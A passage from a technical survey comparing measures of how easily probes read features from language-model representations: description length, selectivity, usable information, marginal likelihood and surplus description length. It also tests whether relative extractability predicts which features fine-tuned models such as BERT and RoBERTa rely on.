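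The representations came from ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT. Its layer 0 gives each word a vector that does not depend on the sentence, and layers 1 and 2 add context. The data were 950,028 words of English text with 45 possible tags. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The table gives code lengths in kilobits (thousands of bits).

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Online code: real | Online code: random | Variational code: real | Variational code: random |
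|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags, because a word's random tag is always the same, while its real tag can change with the sentence ("run" can be a noun or a verb) and layer 0 has no information about the sentence. Yet sending the random tags takes 302 kilobits, and sending the real ones takes 173. Nothing about a new word predicts its random tag, so the first time each word appears, the sender needs nearly as many bits as it would without a probe. Real tags follow patterns, and a probe that has learned them from some words can apply them to others.

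At layer 1, the description length is 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. Context makes the real tags easier to read out, but it presumably makes the word a vector belongs to harder to recover, and the random tags depend only on the word.

The variational code shows the same contrast in probe size. Voita and Titov chose a prior that lets training remove whole units. At layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260. In the online code, the model's part of the code is longer for the random tags because a probe needs a lot of data to learn them well, as Voita (2020) explains. By this account, needing only a small probe and needing only a few examples both indicate a strong regularity in how the representations relate to the labels.

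### How stable are the numbers?

Hewitt and Liang dealt with the problem by searching for a probe small enough to do badly on the random tags. Voita and Titov argue that description length makes this search unnecessary. They tried ten probes, with one or two hidden layers and between 50 and 1,000 units per layer. At layer 0, eight of the ten were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but both codes were shorter for the real tags for all ten.

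Accuracy also depended on the random seed. On the real tags, layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% to 97.48%). The description lengths of the two layers differed clearly across all five seeds.

Mainly the ranking is stable across the ten probes. The online code for the real tags at layer 0 varied only between 163 and 173 kilobits, but the code for the random tags ranged from 275 to 438 kilobits, so the ratio of the two ran from about 0.37 to 0.60. Relative extractability is a ratio of this kind, so its exact value may depend on the probe when one of the features is hard to learn. Random tags are an extreme case, and the ratio would probably vary less for two genuine features.

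In this experiment, the two codes ranked the three layers in the same order, and the online code was always 6% to 17% longer. This close agreement surprised Voita and Titov, because Blier and Ollivier had found a large discrepancy between the codes on images. For the labels of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the variational code took about 24 kilobits and the online code took 4.1. For CIFAR10, the figures were 89 and 45. Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method caused the discrepancy.

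A second experiment compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above layer 0 were random, on seven language tasks. For parts of speech at layer 1, the trained model's accuracy was only two points higher (97.8% against 95.7%), but the online code for the untrained copy was about 50% longer (294 kilobits against 192). For semantic roles, the code was 365 kilobits for the untrained copy and 212 for the trained model.

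The two codes sometimes gave conflicting results here. On coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the online code at layer 2 was shorter for the trained model (55 against 65 kilobits), but the variational code was slightly shorter for the untrained one (54.3 against 56.8). On two other tasks, the codes ranked layers 1 and 2 in opposite orders, by small margins. Small gaps in description length can therefore depend on the choice of code, though large ones seem safe to trust.

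The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe and several rounds of training. Lovering and colleagues chose it, although they trained the rest of the model along with the probe. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure, in bits per label, how well an explanation of a model's answer reveals whether the answer came from the supplied text or from the model's memory.

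### Codes longer than the uniform code

A description length can exceed that of the uniform code because the probe can be overconfident in the early blocks. A probe trained on two or four examples can fit them perfectly and give extreme probabilities to the labels of all other examples.

Suppose this happens with the hard feature in the worked example. On labels 3 to 8, the probes always give 95% probability to one answer and are right half the time. Each correctly predicted label takes 0.07 bits and each wrongly predicted one takes 4.3. The block of two labels now takes 4.4 bits instead of 2.0, and the block of four takes 8.8 instead of 3.6. The total rises from 11.6 to 19.2 bits, more than the 16 bits the uniform code takes, even though the last probe is as good as before. If the easy feature is the spurious one, relative extractability falls from 0.40 to 0.24.

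Blier and Ollivier saw this with a large image network on CIFAR10. After 1,000 examples, the network needed fewer bits per new label than the uniform code, but its total codelength took 5,000 examples to fall below the uniform code's because it had used more bits on the early labels. Statisticians call this delay the catch-up phenomenon.

Lovering and colleagues found a more extreme case in their artificial task with sequences of ten numbers. They used 200,000 examples, for which the uniform code takes 200 kilobits. The feature "the first and last numbers are the same" took 398 kilobits, and "two neighboring numbers are the same" took 242. They attribute the excess over the uniform code to classifiers that overfitted the small early blocks. Some of the difference between 398 and 242 may therefore reflect how overconfident the early classifiers were. This matters little for their comparison,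 because the spurious feature, the presence of the number 2, took only about 0.4 kilobits in both cases. It could matter more when comparing two features of similar difficulty.

The usual remedy is to let the sender switch models between blocks, using a few extra bits to identify the model in use. *Rissanen Data Analysis* uses $\log_2 M$ bits per block to identify one of M models. If the sender in the worked example can choose between the uniform code and the probe, it uses the uniform code for labels 3 to 8 and the probe for the last eight. The total is then 15 bits, including 3 for the choices. On CIFAR10, switching between the uniform code and three trained networks shortened Blier and Ollivier's code from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits. Switching between versions of a single network trained for different lengths of time gave a code almost as short, at 34.9 kilobits.

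Sun and colleagues avoid the unstable start by training the probe on 10% of the data before they begin counting the code length. They also average over ten random orderings of the data, because on a small dataset the code length can depend heavily on which examples come first.

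## How do the other measures of ease differ, and when do they disagree?

Description length is one of several measures of how easily a probe can read out a feature. Most of them summarize the same curve, which Whitney and colleagues call the loss-data curve and which plots a probe's loss against its number of training examples. Description length is the area under this curve, validation loss is its height at one dataset size, and accuracy is a coarser version of that height. Other measures depend on how many examples the probe needs to reach a chosen loss, or on where the curve levels off. If the curves of two features have different shapes, one feature can be easier by one measure and harder by another.

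### Probe accuracy and selectivity

To compute probe accuracy, a researcher trains a probe on the representations and counts the share of held-out labels that it gets right. The result does not reflect how many examples the probe needed, how confident it was, or how much it memorized. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a correction for memorizing. They train the same kind of probe on control labels, such as the random part-of-speech tags that Voita and Titov later reused, and subtract:

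$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

On layer 1 of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most common way of restraining a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

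Control labels have to be learnable through the shortcut a probe might use. Hewitt and Liang gave each word one random tag for the whole dataset because memorizing words is an obvious shortcut in tagging. If they had drawn a new random tag for every occurrence, no probe could have predicted the held-out tags, and every probe would have looked selective.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a different shortcut in probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control.

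Selectivity can also be a misleading measure of a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe for language models, which reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. This made it the worst of the compared probes by selectivity, but comparing trained models with random ones had led to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone, since representations that make words easy to tell apart also help with random tags.

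Selectivity has a further drawback for forecasting. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether representations encode grammar, so they had reason to discount a probe that recognizes individual words. But a fine-tuned model can also recognize individual words, and if that makes a feature easy to learn, a forecast should take it into account.

### Usable information

A probe can have high accuracy even when its loss is no better than guessing. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, trained probes to pick the right answer among four options. One probe had an accuracy of 66.0%, compared with 25% by chance. Its average loss was 1.307 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which is worse than the 1.267 nats from always predicting each answer's overall frequency. This is possible because a probe that always gave the right answer a probability of 27%, and each of the others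 slightly less, would have perfect accuracy and a loss of about 1.31 nats.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure from the loss. The researcher chooses a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, for example all linear probes. The measure compares the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach with the representation X and without it:

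$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

The result, $I_{\mathcal V}$, is the usable information, in bits per label. It can't be negative, because the definition requires the family to include predictors that ignore X. A negative estimate like the one in *Cosine Misleads*, where the loss exceeds that of guessing without X, means that training did not find the family's best probe.

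If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information, which doesn't depend on how hard the information is to use. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it's useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Decryption adds usable information but no mutual information. Similarly, the words of a sentence already determine who followed whom, so BERT's layers can only make that information easier to use.

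The choice of probe family can change which of two features has more usable information. Suppose the first feature is present when exactly one of two numbers in the representation is positive, and the second usually, but not always, matches the sign of a third number. A linear probe can learn nothing about the first feature, so the second has more usable information. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the first feature exactly, so the first then has more. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly notes that features a representation encodes in a highly nonlinear form have high total information but low usable information.

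*Data Checklist* (2024) notes that the family can consist of language models fine-tuned with no frozen weights, as well as probes on a frozen model. The paper also uses a conditional version of the measure, which captures how much information an input gives a model about the label beyond what another attribute provides. In a fully ambiguous training set, this version can't separate the candidate features, because each one determines the label and the other adds nothing.

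Usable information does not depend on how many examples a probe needs, because it describes the best predictor in the family, however much data it takes to find. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimating it from N examples. The bound normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but it is loose. If log probabilities stay within 5 nats of zero, one of its two terms is still about 0.24 nats at 10,000 examples and 90% confidence. The other term, which depends on the complexity of the family, adds to that.

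### Learning speed and the area under one run

Learning speed is the number of training steps or examples a probe needs to reach a given level of performance. It ignores the size of the loss along the way. Suppose a probe for one feature loses 1 bit on each of its first 10 examples and nothing after that, while a probe for another loses 0.3 bits on each of its first 20 and nothing after that. The first feature takes half as many examples to learn, but its total loss is 10 bits, compared with 6 for the second.

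*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same objection to work that equated fast training with a high marginal likelihood. A model that takes more steps to converge than another can still have the higher marginal likelihood if it predicted better at the start.

As an alternative to description length, Lovering and colleagues used the area under the validation loss curve of a single training run. This measure includes the early losses, and it takes much less compute than the online code because the probe trains only once. But the curve plots loss against training steps, and a probe may see the same example dozens of times, so the area depends on the learning rate and batch size as well as on the feature.

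### Marginal likelihood

If θ stands for the probe's weights, the marginal likelihood of a probe family is

$$P(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = \int P(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}, \theta)\, P(\theta)\, d\theta$$

A family gives the true labels a low probability if it is too simple to fit them, or if it is so flexible that it spreads its probability over many other labelings it could have fitted equally well.

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, used this quantity to compare representations. They estimated it for linear probes and for probes with one or two hidden layers, with different amounts of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and kept the highest value for each representation. Across 28 language tasks, random representations never beat pretrained ones on this measure, though they sometimes do on accuracy.

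They also found that fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector built from its parts, had a higher marginal likelihood than BERT for verb tense. It also did better than BERT on all the word-level tasks in Turkish, possibly because Turkish builds words by adding suffixes. BERT was better at labeling grammatical relations between words in every language. Linear probes were rarely the best on these tasks, and some overfitted, so a researcher can't assume that a linear probe is simple enough to avoid overfitting.

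Immer and colleagues note that, unlike Lovering and colleagues, they consider all the features that a representation offers for a task and make no assumption about which are spurious. Their method therefore gives a score for the task as a whole. To compare two features, a researcher would have to compute a marginal likelihood for each feature's labels.

### Why an ideal online code equals the marginal likelihood

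The probability of a whole sequence of labels is the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log_2 P(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 P(y_i \mid x_{1:i}, y_{1:i-1})$$

Each term on the right is the cost of sending one new label to someone who has all the earlier ones, so the sum is the length of an online code with one label per block. The two sides are equal if the predictor for each label is the Bayesian one:

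$$P(y_i \mid x_{1:i}, y_{1:i-1}) = \int P(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid x_{1:i-1}, y_{1:i-1})\, d\theta$$

This is an average over all settings of the probe's weights, and settings that predicted the earlier labels better count for more.

For example, a family might have only two probes, each with a prior weight of one half. One always gives the true label a probability of 0.9, and the other always gives it 0.5. Averaging over the probes gives two labels a joint probability of ½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.5² = 0.53, or 0.92 bits. Calculated one label at a time, the first label has probability 0.7. Observing it raises the weight of the better probe from 0.5 to 0.643, so the second label has probability 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 = 0.757. The product is again 0.53, and the two labels take 0.51 and 0.40 bits.

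The identity also means that the length of an ideal online code doesn't depend on the order of the examples, because the marginal likelihood doesn't. The code lengths of real probes do change with the order, so these probes must depart from the ideal.

Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, worked out one part of the departure. Training a network gives a single setting of the weights instead of an average over all of them. If this setting is a random draw from the Bayesian distribution, the expected code is longer than the ideal one by exactly

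$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\theta \mid D_{<i}) \,\|\, P(\theta \mid D_{<i+1})\big)$$

where $D_{<i}$ stands for the examples before the i-th. Each term measures how much one new example changes the distribution over the weights. In the two-probe family, a sender who draws one probe at random for each label needs 1.03 bits on average instead of 0.92. Averaging the predictions of several draws narrows the gap.

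Gradient descent does not generally produce such draws, but it does for linear models under certain conditions and for neural networks in the limit of infinite width, where training follows a fixed kernel (a function that scores how similar two inputs are). Vision researchers also use such kernels to study how available a cue is to a network. For ordinary networks, Lyle and colleagues only conjecture a similar relationship.

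To test the conjecture, they trained networks of several designs on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and summed each network's losses on successive batches over the run. This sum correlated strongly with test loss, and when a linear layer combined the networks' outputs, it gave more weight to networks with lower test error. In their three tests with linear models, the single-draw estimate was below the true marginal likelihood but picked the same best model. This suggests that an online code can rank probes correctly even if its length is wrong, though the evidence for neural networks is a correlation on small image datasets.

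The online codes used in probing depart from the ideal in other ways too. They use large blocks, send the first block without a model, and often use overconfident probes in the early blocks. For neural probes, the online code is therefore best understood as the description length under a particular training procedure. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines it this way, as the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm.

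### When the curves cross

Suppose a probe for feature A has a loss of 0.6 bits per label on the first 100 labels and 0.1 bits on each later one, while a probe for feature B has a loss of 0.3 bits per label on the first 100 and 0.2 on each later one. B is easier to learn roughly from a few labels, but the probe for A predicts better once it has seen more. In the table, A is the target and B the spurious feature, so relative extractability is B's code length divided by A's.

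| Labels | Code length of A (bits) | Code length of B (bits) | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 70 | 50 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 90 | 90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 210 | 1.40 |

With 200 labels, description length predicts that the model will rely on the spurious feature, B. With 1,000 labels, it predicts that the model will rely on the target feature, A, even though the features and the model are the same. The final probe's loss is lower for A after the first 100 labels, so the two measures disagree between 100 and 400 labels, where B still has the shorter description length.

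Dividing by the number of labels doesn't remove the effect of dataset size. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the uniform code by the online code to make datasets of different sizes comparable, but feature A's compression score would still rise from 2.9 at 200 labels to 6.7 at 1,000.

Whitney and colleagues give an extreme example of this reversal. Each input is a string of d bits, and the label is 1 if a fixed subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the label with some errors, and the other is the raw bits. With few examples, the noisy label is better because a probe can copy it. Once a probe has somewhat more than d examples, it can learn from the raw bits which ones matter and make no errors.

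They found the same thing in real data. On MNIST digits, they compared the raw pixels with representations from a network pretrained on CIFAR10 and from an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input) pretrained on MNIST. With 60 examples, the autoencoder had the shortest code, at 94 nats against 123 for the CIFAR10 network. With 31,936 examples, the CIFAR10 network had the shortest code, at 2,165 nats against 4,898 for the autoencoder. At that size, code length and final loss ranked the raw pixels and the autoencoder differently, since the raw pixels had a slightly longer code (5,002 nats) but a lower final loss. On part-of-speech tags, ELMo's layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 examples and the longest with 474,838.

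Dataset size also affects how much of a representation a probe should use. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) reduced the representations of the Pythia language models to their main directions of variation and trained linear probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With little data, probes on longer-trained models did better with fewer directions, but with more data, their performance improved as they used more directions.

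### Fixing a tolerance

Whitney and colleagues avoid the dependence on n by fixing a tolerance ε, the loss at which a probe counts as having solved the task. With L(i) for the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples, their two measures are

$$\text{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\, L(i) - \varepsilon\big), \qquad \varepsilon\text{SC} = \min\{\, n : L(n) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

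Surplus description length (SDL) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height ε. Epsilon sample complexity (εSC) is the number of examples at which the curve first reaches that line. If the available data run out before the curve reaches the line, both measures give only a lower bound. In the MNIST experiment with 60 examples, none of the three representations solved the task at a tolerance of 0.1 nats, so neither measure could identify the best one.

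For features A and B, the measures give these results:

| Tolerance (bits per label) | Surplus of A | Surplus of B | Labels needed for A | Labels needed for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.15 | 45 | no limit | 100 | never enough |

These numbers depend on the tolerance but no longer on the size of the dataset. B is easier if a loss of 0.2 is good enough; otherwise A is. At a tolerance of exactly 0.2, the two features tie on sample complexity, although A's surplus is four times B's.

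Whitney and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw inputs. In an application, the requirements could determine the tolerance, for instance if a detector with 80% accuracy is sufficient. The choice is harder for a forecast, since nobody specifies how well a fine-tuned model must be able to read a feature before it starts to rely on it. A forecaster does know the size of the fine-tuning set, which is a reason to measure description length at that size. Whitney and colleagues accept a similar argument for ordinary validation accuracy when only a fixed set of data will ever be available.

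Several recent papers draw the line at the final probe's loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treat the area above that loss as the description length of the trained model. Yang and colleagues use nearly the same quantity in the proof mentioned earlier.

This area is a poor measure of ease on its own. At 1,000 labels it is 50 bits for A and 10 for B, so B looks easier even though its total code is longer. In the extreme case, where a feature's labels are random coin flips, a sensible probe has a loss of 1 bit per label throughout. The area above the final loss is then zero, so the unlearnable feature looks easiest.

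### One task, several measures

Part-of-speech tagging on ELMo allows the best comparison of the measures, because three groups used the same task, data and pretrained model. In the table, the linear probe's accuracy and selectivity come from Hewitt and Liang, and the online code comes from Voita and Titov, whose probe had two hidden layers. The last three rows come from Whitney and colleagues, who used about half the data and a tolerance of 0.1 nats.

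| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Easier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Online code | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | 1 |
| Final loss | 0.08 nats | 0.09 nats | 1 |
| Surplus description length | 2,765 nats | 7,070 nats | 1 |
| Epsilon sample complexity | 237,967 words | 474,838 words | 1 |

Selectivity is the only measure that ranks layer 2 above layer 1. The linear probe is 0.6 points less accurate on layer 2 for the real tags but about 6 points less accurate for the random ones, so selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 make more use of word identity, which is harder to recover from layer 2. They may be right, and that would matter for deciding which layer represents grammar better. But selectivity is misleading here as a measure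 of how easily a classifier can learn the tags.

The other measures give the same order but differ in the size of the gap. The final losses are almost the same, the online code is 20% longer for layer 2, and the surplus is more than twice as large. Relative extractability is a ratio, so a forecast that depends on its size would change considerably with the choice of measure.

### Are description-length probes necessary?

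Voita and Titov argued for description length partly by observing that probes on an untrained network can be nearly as accurate as probes on a trained one, even though the untrained network's probes have much longer codes. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, offer another explanation for the similar accuracies. They examined 17 datasets from the usual collection of probing tasks and found that many test items also occur in the training data. In the Penn Treebank part-of-speech data, a rule that memorizes the training labels was enough for 97% of the test words. A probe on an untrained network can do well on such items by memorizing them.

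They then removed the items that this rule could solve. On the remaining Penn Treebank words, a linear probe scored 83% on BERT and 25% on a copy of BERT with random weights. For semantic roles, the scores were 68% and 44%. In 11 of the 17 datasets, accuracy fell more for the random network than for the pretrained one. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that ordinary accuracy is enough to separate pretrained from random networks if the test set is clean. However, a linear probe that decided whether two words are grammatically linked still scored about the same on both networks in the Penn Treebank data (64% and 63%), though a larger probe found a difference.

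They also make a theoretical objection. For a simple model with p weights and n examples, a standard approximation puts the model's part of the description length at (p/2) log n. This term doesn't depend on the representations, so it would add the same amount for a pretrained and a random network.

The approximation does not seem to fit these probes. A linear probe that predicts 45 tags from ELMo's 1,024 numbers per word has about 46,000 weights. With 950,028 examples, the formula gives around 458 kilobits for the probe alone, yet Voita and Titov's entire online code for layer 1 took 96 kilobits, even though their probe was much larger. The approximation assumes that there are many examples per weight and that every weight counts, but Immer and colleagues found that the best linear probes had many weights close to zero.

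Ray Choudhury and Kalra's argument concerns comparisons of a pretrained network with a random one on large datasets, and they say it is not a general criticism of description-length probes. A forecaster compares two features in the same pretrained network, where both probes may reach almost perfect accuracy on a clean test set. Filtering the test set can't distinguish the features in that case, and it requires knowing which shortcut the test set contains. Repeated words also shorten an online code, since a probe can memorize them from earlier blocks.

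Two studies from 2026 test how far one can trust code lengths in other settings. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models on invented associations, choosing the rule that generates the labels so that the true amount of information was known, from 4 to 512 bits. The online code ranked all five conditions correctly when the sender could use the original model for blocks where that gave a shorter code. Its code lengths were 1.1 to 3.5 times the true values. If the error varied this much between two equally difficult features, one could look about three times as hard as the other.

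Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, shows that a compression score can mislead when it mostly reflects structure irrelevant to the later task. Li pretrained small transformers on two artificial datasets. One had a lot of regular background structure but rarely contained the pattern that determines the label in the later task. The other had a simpler background and nearly always contained the pattern. The score, which depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts its pretraining data, was higher for the first dataset in all three seeds. In two of the three, however, probes were more accurate on the model pretrained on the second dataset when the background changed. Lovering and colleagues avoid this particular failure because they compute description length from the labels of each feature separately.

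The last table lists the measures with their costs and weaknesses. The number of training runs is for one feature and one random seed.

| Measure | Cost | Pretrained model frozen? | Changes with dataset size? | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | One probe | Usually | Yes | Nearly equal scores for features of very different difficulty |
| Selectivity | Two probes | Usually | Yes | Favors representations in which words are hard to identify |
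| Usable information | One probe, ideally with a lot of data | Either | Only the estimate does | Ignores the number of examples needed; ranking depends on the probe family |
| Learning speed | One run, with regular tests | Either | No, once the probe reaches the threshold | Ignores the size of early losses |
| Area under one run's validation loss | One run, with regular tests | Either | Yes | Depends on learning rate and batch size |
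| Online code | About ten probes | Usually | Yes | Rankings can reverse as data grow; overconfident early probes lengthen the code |
| Area above the final loss | About ten probes | Usually | Yes | Pure noise looks easy |
| Surplus description length | About ten probes | Usually | No, once the probe reaches the tolerance | Ranking depends on the tolerance; infinite if the tolerance is too strict |
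| Epsilon sample complexity | Several probes, to search for the crossing point | Usually | No, once the probe reaches the tolerance | Ranking depends on the tolerance; ignores the size of early losses |
| Marginal likelihood | An approximate Bayesian fit for each probe design | Usually | Yes | Only approximate for neural probes; depends on the prior |

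## Does description length predict what fine-tuned language models rely on?

Lovering and colleagues tested the forecast on small networks that classify sequences of numbers and on five language models that judge English sentences. Each time, they measured the description lengths of a target and a spurious feature, then measured how much counterevidence the model needed before it stopped relying on the spurious one. The forecast worked well for BERT and RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of BERT. It worked less well for the other three models, and some of its success may come from how the team measured the target's description length.

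### Sequences of numbers

The inputs are sequences of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The classifier is an LSTM, a small recurrent network that reads the sequence one number at a time. The spurious feature is always the presence of a 2, and the experimenters tested it against four target features. Each training set holds 200,000 sequences, and the experimenters replaced up to half of these with s-only sequences.

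Three of the same researchers, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, had already trained a similar network on the same four targets and measured description lengths themselves in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020). The table gives all the measurements in kilobits. The spurious feature has a description length of about 0.4 kilobits.

| Target feature | Lovering and colleagues: "both" against s-only | Lovering and colleagues: t-only against "neither" | Jha and colleagues: feature present against absent |
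|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs in the sequence | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| The first two numbers are the same | 176 | 194 | 80 |
| Two neighboring numbers are the same | 242 | 249 | about 250 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 398 | 607 | 120 |

The forecast uses the "both" against s-only column. By that measure, the presence of a 1 is slightly easier to learn than the presence of a 2, with a relative extractability of about 1.26. The other targets are 400 to 1,100 times harder to learn than the spurious feature.

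When the target was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors on any of the four groups once 0.1% of the training set, or 200 sequences, was s-only. When the target was that the first and last numbers match, the network kept making errors even after much of the training data contradicted the spurious feature. It also did worse on the other two hard targets until the counterevidence was strong. All three hard targets have a relative extractability of 0.001 or 0.002, so the experiment in effect compares one easy target with three hard ones. Lovering and colleagues concede that more features with a wider spread would strengthen the result.

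The measurements also differ on which hard feature is hardest. Matching first and last numbers has a description length of 120 kilobits in one study and 398 or 607 in the other, and Jha and colleagues rank it as easier than matching neighbors. They probed ordinary sequences with and without the feature, while the later measurements kept the presence of a 2 constant. Description length evidently separates "contains a 1" from the other features, but I would not trust how it ranks the others.

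The earlier study also added t-only sequences to the training data, which the later one did not. Across 1,191 trained networks, having more s-only sequences was associated with higher accuracy on s-only tests but had no significant relationship to accuracy on t-only tests. This was clearest when the target feature was matching neighbors. With as many s-only as "both" sequences in training, the network stopped using the spurious feature, the 2, but still made little use of the matching neighbors unless the training set also had a great many t-only sequences.

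Adding up to about 2,000 t-only sequences, or 1% of the training set, either left accuracy on "neither" and s-only sequences flat or lowered it. Jha and colleagues suggest that the network had replaced "no 2 means label 0" with "no 2 means label 1", which still relies on the spurious feature.

### Twenty pairs of grammar features

For the English experiments, Lovering and colleagues wrote templates for three kinds of grammatical rule: subject–verb agreement, the rule about words like "ever", and filler-gap dependencies, in which a verb may lack its object if a word like "what" stands in for it. For example, "I know what you recognized" is acceptable, but "I know that you recognized" is not.

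The target feature is always whether the sentence obeys the rule. The spurious features include sentence length, verb tense, whether a noun is singular or plural, and the presence of particular words. Combining them with simpler and harder versions of the templates gave 20 pairs of features: seven for agreement, four for "ever" words and nine for filler-gap dependencies.

The models were BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 (an OpenAI model that predicts the next word), T5 (a Google model pretrained to turn one text into another) and an LSTM that starts from GloVe vectors. GloVe gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so the LSTM has pretrained knowledge of words but not of grammar. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 2,000 sentences at every s-only rate from 0% to 50%.

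To get the spurious feature's description length, they trained a classifier to tell s-only sentences from "neither" sentences. For the target, they would have liked to use t-only sentences, but most of the tasks have none, so the classifier had to tell "both" sentences from s-only ones. These are BERT's description lengths, in bits, for three of the pairs about agreement:

| Spurious feature competing with subject–verb agreement | Spurious feature | Target | Relative extractability |
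|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees with the nearest noun | 305 | 113 | 2.7 |
| Noun before the verb is singular | 77 | 93 | 0.83 |
| Sentence begins with particular words, such as "often" | 12 | 150 | 0.08 |

When the competitor is agreement with the nearest noun, the target is clearly the easier feature, so BERT is predicted to need no counterexamples. The learning curves, which plot the error on s-only sentences against the s-only rate, show that BERT's error for such pairs was low even at a rate of 0%. The opening word "often" is a very easy competitor, with a description length of only 12 bits. For pairs like this one, BERT's error started high and fell only when s-only sentences made up a much larger share of the training data.

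For the middle pair, with the piano teachers and the lawyer, the forecast depends on the model. Relative extractability is 0.83 for BERT, 0.46 for GPT-2 and 1.05 for T5. If these ratios are comparable between models, GPT-2 should need the most counterexamples and T5 the fewest. They may not be comparable, because T5 needed more evidence than BERT overall. That was possibly because the researchers replaced T5's usual text output with a linear classifier, and they warn against reading much into the difference.

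The target's description length depends on the feature it competes with. For BERT, the filler-gap rule in the simpler templates takes 223 bits when the competitor is a set of words and 443 when it is sentence length. The classifier has to detect the rule on different sentences in the two cases, and in the length pair those sentences are presumably all long. Relative extractability therefore describes a pair of features in a particular dataset.

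### The correlations

In an earlier version of the paper, the outcome is the threshold, the lowest s-only rate at which the F-score passes 0.99. The test set has 1,000 sentences each from the "both", "neither" and s-only groups. A model that relies only on the spurious feature accepts all the "both" and s-only sentences, so its F-score is about 0.67. A model that makes no other mistakes can pass 0.99 only if it accepts at most 20 of the s-only sentences, so at the threshold the spurious feature has almost no effect on the model's decisions.

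The table shows rank correlations between this threshold and several forecasts, over all 20 pairs. A rank correlation compares two orderings and ranges from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The ratio should correlate negatively with the threshold, because an easier target should need less counterevidence. The last column uses the area under the validation loss curve of one training run instead of the description length.

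| Model | Target alone | Spurious feature alone | Ratio (relative extractability) | Difference | Ratio, using area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 | −0.84 | −0.64 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.73 | −0.72 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| GloVe LSTM | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.56 |

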